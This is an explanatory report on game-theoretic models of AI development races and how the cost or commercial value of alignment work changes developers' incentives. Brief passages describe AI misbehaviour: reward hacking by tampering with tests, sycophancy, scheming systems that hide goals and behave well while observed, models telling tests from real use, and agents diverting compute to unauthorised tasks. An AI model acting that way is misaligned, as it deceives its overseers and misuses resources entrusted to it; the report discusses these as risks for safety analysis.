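# AI race models when alignment work makes products more valuable

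## What do race models assume about the cost of safety?

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which developers compete to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) and each chooses how much safety work to do. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written such models since at least 2013. Most find that competition leads developers to take fewer precautions than they would all prefer, and most assume that safety work slows a developer down.

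Suppose a company has just finished the main training run of a new AI system, and a rival is three weeks behind. The company could release the system next week, or it could first spend a month on alignment, which means making the system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. If the extra month only lowers the chance of disaster, the company gives up its lead for a benefit it shares with everyone else. But the month might also produce a system that follows instructions more faithfully and breaks fewer things, and customers might pay more for that than the lead was worth. Which of these is true is an empirical question, but most race models assume an answer in the formula that decides who wins.

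### The 2013 model

Game theorists predict what competitors will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in a race every developer may wish that all of them were more careful but still lose by being careful alone.

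According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formalise this race to the bottom for very powerful AI. Later modellers still use its set-up, in which n teams each try to build the first such system. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as hoped with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

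A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

μ is the range of abilities. Since safety only runs from 0 to 1, μ measures how much differences in ability matter compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution improves its score by a tenth of the range of abilities, which will seldom change the winner. If μ is 0.1, it gains ten times that range, so the winner depends mainly on how much each team skimps.

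Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to AI researchers' real position, since they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All n teams face the same decision, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

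- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because capabilities spread evenly over a range of width μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The gain from cutting is therefore εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The loss from cutting is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance, so se/μ = 1/n, and

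s = μ/(en).

Each team gains by moving its level of precautions toward μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. When μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With maximum enmity and μ = 1, that probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

Suppose instead that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team leads the second by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to drop its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. Standing back is worth s(1 − e). The second team prefers to stand back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. The leader's safety therefore rises with the size of its lead until it reaches 1, and is close to zero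 in a near tie.

In the intermediate case, private information, each team knows only its own capability x. Equilibrium safety is then x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. For μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
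| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, adding teams raises the danger and reducing enmity lowers it. With private information and a large μ, however, extra teams can make the race safer, because it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams have no information, because teams that know how close the contest is have more reason to cut their precautions.

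### The minus sign

The analysis above depends on the score c − s, in which adding one unit of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume this tradeoff without arguing for it, because they want to know what follows if teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. They treat the size of that advantage as mostly a fact about the technology, suggesting only that research might favour approaches where skimping gains little. A large μ makes the penalty for safety small relative to differences in capability, but no value of μ removes it or turns it into a benefit. The gain from cutting safety in the derivation above, ε/μ, exists only because lowering s raises the score.

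*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the same model to study a pledge by AI firms to share extreme profits. It explicitly assumes that the technical standards needed for higher safety are costly and so slow development.

The 2013 model also uses a single variable, s, for both a team's precautions and the probability that nothing goes wrong. In practice, a developer chooses how much effort to put into safety, and how much safety results depends on how good the available methods are. If the methods improve, the developer may take more risks, since each one has become less dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation, and the model cannot represent it.

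The general race argument can hold even if safety work contributes something to speed. In a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the argument requires only that investments in responsible development contribute less to speed than the other investments open to a company. They expect responsible development to require spending on data, testing and research, and perhaps to lose a company the advantage of being first, though they concede that being first is sometimes no advantage.

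Given that footnote, the company with a month to spend could improve its product through alignment work and still be making a sacrifice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of alignment work raises sales by 2 percent and a month of work on coding ability raises them by 5 percent. A company under pressure will pick coding, and the race will go on much as before. Showing that alignment work has some commercial value is therefore not enough to overturn the usual prediction, because the work has to compete with the next best use of the same people and chips.

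Most recent models still assume that more safety means less speed or capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that safety comes only from waiting. The probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do all human cognitive work) turns out aligned is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast developers learn from that research. A developer that deploys at once is almost certain to deploy a misaligned system. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either pause, with safety at 1, or race, with safety at 0.85, and write that "safety acts as a tax on capability". In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split scarce resources between speed and safety.

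In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each company divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable systems and safety research, so a larger share for safety means a smaller share for something else. In the full-speed scenario, half the computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Gan leaves income from customers out of the payoff that drives the race, to isolate the incentive to go faster. This simplification is reasonable for that purpose, but it means that a company in the model cannot earn anything by making its product safer. Gan relaxes the trade-off in one respect by assuming that half of the baseline growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power.

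Other models treat the cost of safety as a matter of timing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy and finds that first-mover advantages can lead them to deploy too early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety advances at a fixed rate that firms do not control.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played in pairs, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, but it added to the player's private risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose Unsafe.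 In exploratory analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and compares language models with human players.

This is useful evidence about how people behave when safety is slow, but not about whether safety is slow, because the experimenters wrote the ratio of 1.5 to 1 into the rules. Agreement among the theoretical models isn't evidence that safety is slow either, because they all assume it.

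*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not assume that safety makes a product less useful, but it models a supply chain rather than a race. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which are harmed by embarrassing outputs, such as bad legal advice to a travel agency's customers. Tsoy supposes that the firms have already decided how cautious they want the system to be. Extra safety data then only brings the system closer to that target, so it costs money but never makes the product less useful. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors of this kind and excludes the catastrophic risks that race models are mainly about.

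### Taxes and windfalls

People who work on alignment use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned and not merely capable. The entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of alignment took place, describes a scale from "No Tax", the best case, where aligning a system loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. In a 2020 talk cited in the EA Forum's own entry, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished getting developers to accept the tax, by persuasion or coordination, from finding ways to reduce it.

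What the alignment tax consists of depends on how companies do alignment. A language model first learns from a huge body of text. Post-training is all the later work that shapes how the model behaves as a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this stage. Companies therefore now work on both alignment and usefulness during post-training, and it is not always clear which of them a given week of work was for.

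In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of post-training, people compare pairs of answers from the model. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, separated the costs of alignment work into three kinds in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

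- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing power needed to win the ability back. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned twin, the tax is 100 percent.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of the work: researchers, computing power, payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20 percent of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath it. Most of that expense does not grow with the size of the model.
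- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. The steps of RLHF follow one another, from collecting prompts and sample answers to training the reward model and testing the result. They took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of the post about three, since the team could reuse code and data.

Leike warned against extrapolating the fall from nine months to three, because once systems do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need methods that were still unfinished when he wrote. He also thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. But the performance tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores on standard tests.

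More recent usage tends to mix these senses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic data about AI behaviour to a model's initial training, measures a technique's "safety tax" by how complicated the technique is to implement and how much it reduces the model's general ability. The paper claims that developers are more likely to adopt simpler techniques that reduce ability less.

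A company also has to consider the net effect of alignment work on its income over the next three to twelve months. This figure can differ in sign from the others. A method can take months and a large budget and still leave the company commercially better off than if it had skipped the work, provided the product sells well enough. This case, which a score of c − s rules out, is called an "alignment windfall" or a "negative alignment tax".

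Even if alignment work makes current products more valuable, a safe and very powerful AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. Many people mean this extra difficulty when they talk about the alignment tax. A technique might make today's chatbot better behaved and more profitable while the shortest route to a far more capable system remained an unsafe one. Optimism about current products therefore doesn't justify optimism about more powerful systems without further argument.

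### Alignment that buyers notice

The further argument has to distinguish between two kinds of alignment work. Rewarded alignment produces results that customers notice quickly and will pay for, such as a system that follows instructions reliably. Other work, such as ruling out that a system has hidden goals, is unrewarded alignment because buyers cannot see its results or do not pay for them.

Many problems fall in between. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded instead of doing what was wanted. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training relies on stand-ins for what developers care about, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing automated tests for working code. A system that tampers with the tests has hacked its reward. If the customer's program then crashes, the customer will notice and complain,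 but if it fails quietly a year later, they may never trace the cause. Sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is more awkward because some customers like it.

The extreme case is scheming, in which a system hides misaligned goals and behaves well while observed so that it can pursue them later. Until it stopped behaving well, such a system would look like an excellent product. Tests before release offer limited protection, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Ordinary buyers are less able than testers to judge safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that markets often favour capability over safety partly because customers struggle to evaluate how safe an AI system is and may choose by features and performance instead.

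The 2013 model represents all of this with a single variable, s. But the company with a rival three weeks behind could spend the whole month on faults that customers complain about, recover the cost in sales, and do nothing about hidden goals. Its chance of causing a disaster would then fall only through spillover, meaning progress on unrewarded alignment that comes as a by-product of the rewarded kind.

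## What happens to the race when safety costs less, or pays for itself?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. To see how much depends on that reduction, we can write the score as c − τs, where τ (tau) is the tax rate on safety. At τ = 1 this is the original model. At τ = 0 safety has no effect on the score, and below zero it helps a team win. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such a rate, so the results that follow are an original extension of their model, not published findings.

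### A tax rate in the 2013 model

For any positive τ, a race with tax rate τ is the 2013 race with μ replaced by μ/τ. Whoever has the highest score wins, and dividing every score by τ does not change who that is. The scores become c/τ − s, so capabilities that ran from 0 to μ now run from 0 to μ/τ. The rest of the game stays the same, because payoffs depend on who wins and how safe the winner is. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities.

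When no team knows any team's capability, equilibrium safety becomes

s = μ/(τen),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. As before, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them.

For two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 0.5, the race is dangerous at τ = 1. Putting μ/τ into the 2013 formulas gives these probabilities of disaster.

| Tax rate τ | No information | Private information | Public information |
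|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no information, each team takes full precautions once the tax τ is at most μ/(en), which is 0.25 here. So in this case the tax only has to be small, not negative, for the danger to disappear.

How small the tax must be depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them. Two teams are perfectly safe at a tax of 0.25, but five teams face a 60 percent chance of disaster at that rate and would need a tax of 0.1 or less to be perfectly safe. Halving the enmity doubles the tax that teams can tolerate. A technique's tax may therefore be low enough for an industry with two friendly leaders but too high for one with five bitter rivals.

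With public information, by contrast, some risk remains until the tax reaches zero. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team must give up Δ/τ units of safety to overtake, so a lower tax lets the leader be more careful. The leader's safety is Δ/(τe), capped at 1. But the top two teams can be almost level, and then any positive tax gives them a reason to cut safety. In the example, once τ is small, each percentage point of tax adds about two percentage points of risk.

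For example, suppose a company's rival is three weeks behind, and the company's full safety programme would delay release by four weeks. With capability measured in weeks and e = 1, the company can carry out three quarters of the programme without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If the same work also saves two weeks that the company would otherwise have spent fixing the product, the net delay is two weeks. Because that is shorter than its three-week lead, the company can carry out the whole programme, even though the savings offset only half of the delay.

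At τ = 0 the division is undefined, but full safety is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other teams do, because cutting safety can't help a team win and makes a win less valuable. Below zero, cutting safety also makes a team less likely to win. The number of teams and their enmity no longer matter, and competition now pushes towards safety.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that safety is a single quantity taxed at one rate, so a fall in τ lowers the tax on the last unit as much as on the first. Real precautions probably aren't like that. Suppose the first 80 percent of safety is free and the last 20 percent is taxed at the full rate of 1. The total tax on perfect safety is then 0.2. If that tax were spread evenly, the two teams in the example would choose perfect safety under no information, because 0.2 is below their limit of 0.25. With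 the tax concentrated at the end, both teams stop at s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Making the first 80 percent profitable would not change this, because the teams' choice depends on the tax on the next unit of safety, which can be high even when the average is low.

The extension also gives every team the same tax rate and assumes that they all know it. If developers believed the tax was high when it was low, they would still cut safety. The prize for winning stays at 1 however safe the product is, so safety can benefit a team only by helping it win. The formula leaves out the further reason for care that a company would have if its safer product earned more after the race.

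### Safety spending and the price of computing power

Most published models handle the cost of safety differently. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses an amount x for performance and z for safety, then

p = B·x^β and s = A·z^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is a developer's performance, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. The odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster are now s, so s = 4 means a four in five chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow as that spending increases.

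The remaining parameter, θ (theta), measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax and a low or negative θ as little or no tax. They suggest θ might be low when the market regards only safe systems as performing well. Their example is driverless cars, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

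But a negative θ means that spending on performance makes a system safer, which is different from alignment work paying for itself. The formula for p does not contain z, so spending on safety never improves performance. However low θ is, a developer that moves a chip from performance to safety lowers its chance of winning. The model could represent the car whose safety attracts buyers only if safety spending raised p. Jensen and colleagues add that a tax can also return when a company decides how to use what it has built. Letting a car drive itself on city streets as well as highways makes it more useful, but also makes the same level of safety more expensive.

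The value of θ affects what a government should do about the price of computing power. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so they rise by 41 percent if θ = 0, stay the same if θ = 1, and fall by 29 percent if θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. When θ is lower, a tax on chips makes disaster more likely, because developers that buy less computing power also produce less safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, relates this to the argument for slowing AI down. Raising the price is likely to help if safety research needs a growing share of computing power as systems improve,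 but otherwise this argument for raising it fails.

Which developer it is better to subsidise also depends on θ. Suppose one developer is better than its rival at turning computing power into performance, and either of them could cause a disaster. At low θ, a modest subsidy improves safety more if it goes to the weaker developer. Both are willing to spend on safety, and a wider gap would push the weaker one to spend less on it. When θ is high enough, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it to underspend on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

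A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1, because its rivals practically cannot compete and it can focus on safety. Jensen and colleagues point out that this result assumes a fixed prize. It is no longer strictly true if developers also value high performance for its own sake, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner. They could not solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's spending in response to the other's until neither changed. They checked their claims at many chosen parameter values, so the claims are well tested but not proven.

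A commercial reward for safety would take one more factor in the formula for performance:

p = B·x^β·z^γ,

where γ (gamma) measures how much safety spending improves the product. This version is again an extension and not part of the paper. A developer that wanted only to win, and gave no thought to disaster, would now divide its computing power between safety and performance in the ratio γ to β. In the published version it would spend nothing on safety. With invented values of 0.1 for γ and 0.5 for β, safety would get one sixth of the total. It would get no more than that, because beyond one sixth the next chip does more for the product when the developer uses it for performance. So a reward of this kind puts a floor under safety spending, and anything above the floor still has to come from concern about disaster.

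### Safety that advances at its own speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gives up speed for safety. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Firms spend nothing to raise the threshold, but a careful firm advances at speed g when it could have advanced at speed 1. The nearest thing to a tax rate in this model is therefore 1 − g.

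Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is ahead under pacing, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait. A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate b with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs.

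- If the risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Two firms that race together gain that much extra growth in profit over two that pace, and the gain outweighs the danger.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)a in profit growth, but the danger it avoids is worth more to it.
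- If the risk lies between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. The firms would both be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and the risk is 0.3 per unit of time. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. At g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

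As in the tax extension, cheaper safety favours restraint. But the 2013 model predicts one outcome for each tax rate, while here, over some range of safety costs, cheaper safety makes restraint possible without ensuring it. Two firms that expect each other to race will keep racing even after most of the reason to do so has gone. At that point, an agreement between them, or a credible sign that each will slow down if the other does, could matter more than further improvement in safety methods.

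Racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Suppose that the risk starts at zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. As g approaches 1, the profit from racing shrinks, because racing is hardly faster than pacing. But the danger shrinks too, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. With values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations (a = 2, b = 1 and a discount rate of 3), their formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium whenever each unit of distance adds 4 or less to the risk, however close g is to 1. This can't happen under constant risk, because firms face the full danger as soon as they cross the threshold. Whether the race ends when safety nearly keeps up with capability therefore depends on how dangerous it is to be slightly above the threshold, which nobody has measured.

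A better safety method might also raise g in this model, which favours pacing because careful firms wait less. Or it might lower the danger of being a given distance above the threshold, which favours racing because firms have less to fear from going fast. A method that did both would have an uncertain effect on the race.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that build systems internally before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lead before its rival finds out. When the risk is high enough for pacing but never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the delay between building and release is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on internal progress would shorten the time a firm can hide that progress. Openness helps here, unlike in the 2013 model, because these firms watch each other and can respond, while the teams in that model choose their safety once.

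Profit in this model depends on the two firms' capabilities, not on safety. If customers paid less for a product whose capability exceeded the threshold, the return on that extra capability would fall from a to some smaller number. Both cutoffs would fall too, and if the discount were as large as a, a firm would gain nothing by exceeding the threshold even if disaster were impossible. Tsoy's supply-chain model gives a reason to expect some discount of this kind. Business customers in that model bear part of the cost of errors, so a provider can charge them higher access fees for a safer system.

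### When safety pays and developers still hurry

Firms can still gain by releasing early even when safety is rewarded. In a model by Choi and colleagues, only a safe technology earns a profit. An unsafe one may cause a catastrophe, and the firm is liable for part of the harm. Each of two firms can release its system immediately or spend the first period testing it, and a firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market. If the tests show for certain whether a system is safe, the two firms would earn the most in total by both waiting, in the cases they study. Competition can still lead both to release immediately.

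In this model, the market rewards both firms for having a safe product, but they lack the time to find out whether theirs is safe. Choi and colleagues find that the temptation to release early grows with the first-mover advantage and with the similarity of the two technologies. If the systems are alike and one turns out to be safe, the other probably is too, and a firm that waited will have lost customers for nothing. So even when safety makes a product more valuable, checking for it can still put a firm at a disadvantage.

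*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a case where misalignment directly costs an AI system's owner money. Firms give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks that nobody authorised. Diversion makes useful computing power more valuable in production, and this price effect restrains the agents. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone. Such a loss would reduce the return on production more than an agent's reward for diverting, so a higher risk weakens the restraint. The model can have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. Pinter's central estimates point, for now, to a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. However, the estimates rely on parameter values that frontier AI models suggested as plausible, which is weak support for a forecast.

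*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to alignment work with a negative performance tax, because it considers the possibility that safety research also advances capability. In its model, a regulator must fix how one company divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. The regulator chooses among rules that keep the shares constant, and limits both the delay to new capabilities and the loss of service to customers. The regulator's ignorance makes little difference if safety research does not advance capability. Under the main limit on lost service, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator would achieve. The gap can reach 5.9 points if safety research does advance capability, because it then causes less delay and less loss of service, and an informed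 regulator would assign more computing power to it within the same limits.

A company in a race might use the savings to go faster. In Gan's model of three competing companies, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if no company changed speed. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. This effect, called risk compensation, can be stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which cheaper alignment may not raise total safety until its cost has fallen a long way.

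It is hard to say how far the cost of safety has already fallen, partly because companies do not keep the necessary accounts. In the paper on computing power, Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety. The estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and it covers only the computing power used for work the company called safety research, which is different from τ. To find τ, the company would also have to know how much faster it would have moved, or how much more it would have sold, without that work.

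## What if customers reward only some kinds of alignment?

Armstrong and colleagues use a single safety level for both the alignment that customers reward and the alignment they don't, so treating them separately requires a second level. Like the tax rate, the version below is this report's extension of the 2013 model, not a published result.

Suppose rewarded alignment adds v to a team's score. A team that skipped any of it would be less likely to win, so every team does all of it. Unrewarded alignment, h, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (everything that could be done) and lowers the score by τh. The team with the highest c + v − τh wins.

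Every team has the same v, so v has no effect on who wins. The company with a rival three weeks behind might save two weeks by fixing the faults that customers complain about, but the rival saves two weeks in the same way and is still three weeks behind. Each company has to do the rewarded work to avoid losing ground, but this gives neither of them extra time for unrewarded work. The lead does change if one company is better at the rewarded work. If the leader saves four weeks and its rival two, the lead grows to five weeks, and the leader has time for more unrewarded work.

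Between equal rivals, then, rewarded alignment matters only through what it does for safety. That depends on how it combines with the unrewarded kind.

### Two layers of protection

Suppose first that the two kinds of work are separate layers, and a disaster happens only if both fail. Ordinary product testing might remove some dangerous behaviour that a search for hidden goals would otherwise have had to catch. If rewarded work alone prevents a disaster with probability a, and unrewarded work catches a fraction h of the disasters that remain, then

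P(safe) = a + (1 − a)h.

Every team does the rewarded work anyway, so the share a takes no extra effort. Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, and one team lowers h by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by τε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth P(safe) × e. The gain from cutting is therefore τεe × P(safe)/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by (1 − a)ε. The loss from cutting is (1 − a)ε/n.

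The gain and the loss balance when P(safe) = μ(1 − a)/(τen). Teams cannot cut h below zero, so the equilibrium P(safe) is the larger of this number and a, capped at 1.

The free share lowers the formula's result because unrewarded work sets a team back as much in the race as it did before, but prevents fewer disasters. When rewarded work already stops a tenth of disasters, unrewarded work prevents a tenth fewer than it otherwise would, so teams do less of it.

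These are the probabilities of a safe outcome for two teams with e = 1, μ = 0.5 and τ = 1. The earlier tables gave probabilities of disaster.

| Free share a | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 58% |

With no information, a small free share of safety makes the race more dangerous. As a rises from 0 to 0.2, teams cut unrewarded work, h, from 25 percent of the maximum to zero, which removes more safety than the free share adds. After that they have nothing left to cut, so any further free safety makes the race safer. The race becomes safer than it was at the start only when a exceeds μ/(τen), the amount of safety teams would have chosen without any free share, which is 25 percent here.

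The damage can be worse when teams start out careful. If μ is 2 instead of 0.5, the same two teams take full precautions when a = 0. At a = 0.5 they do no unrewarded work, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

The net increase in danger occurs within the model, but the other two columns show that it is fragile. With public information and maximum enmity, the second team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it will overtake whenever it can. The leader has to keep h so low that the rival could not overtake even by dropping all its unrewarded work. That limit depends on the size of the lead and on τ, but not on a, so the leader does as much unrewarded work as before and the free share only adds to safety. With milder enmity, safety can again fall slightly. At e = 0.5, a free share of 0.1 lowers the probability of a safe outcome under public information from 33 to 32 percent.

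### How competition uses up a safety breakthrough

A developer that cuts unrewarded work because rewarded work has made the cut less dangerous is engaging in risk compensation. The usual examples come from road safety and health. People may drive faster, for instance, because they have seat belts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. Hedlund listed four factors: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they control the situation. An AI developer seems to score high on all four. It knows which safety methods it uses, forms its own view of how well they work, has rivals to beat, and decides what to build and when to release it.

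The best-known treatment of risk compensation in AI races is the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager and four co-authors set out in a 2022 working paper. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Why, several years later, are the systems that companies deploy as risky as before?

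In the model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. The breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer system. But each company can also use the breakthrough to build a more capable system, at a level of risk it would previously have refused. If its rivals do this, a company that doesn't will fall behind. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains that this kind of competition can completely erode the breakthrough's benefit.

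The exception is a company at the "performance boundary", where more performance has become prohibitively expensive. It cannot convert a safety improvement into more capability, so the improvement always reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary, because nothing else was holding them back. Oddly, a modest safety breakthrough may therefore do the most good in an industry of reckless companies, since more cautious companies still have room to respond by increasing performance. Modeling Cooperation adds that if safety research also pushes the boundary outwards, companies at the boundary will offset some of the safety gain too, though probably less of it.

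The two-layer model follows the same pattern. Its equivalent of the performance boundary is h = 0, where teams have dropped all unrewarded work and cannot go faster by dropping more. Free safety is partly or wholly used up until teams reach that point, after which it adds in full.

The two models differ in how likely a breakthrough is to leave the world worse off. In the safety-performance model, this can happen only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and a net rise in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The two-layer model also uses a particular formula to produce its net rise, and the table shows how easily that rise disappears when teams know more about each other. Partial compensation, as in Gan's model of three companies, is the safer prediction.

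*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a related model of states that compete to deploy a risky technology, is less reassuring. In each period, a state can deploy a safer version, deploy a more capable one, or wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford and colleagues find that making the technology safer can raise the total risk, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower when enmity is higher, because bitter rivals need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version and are more likely to be doing so already. The two-layer model gives the same pattern under no information, where halving the enmity in the example raises the free share needed for a net benefit from 25 to 50 percent.

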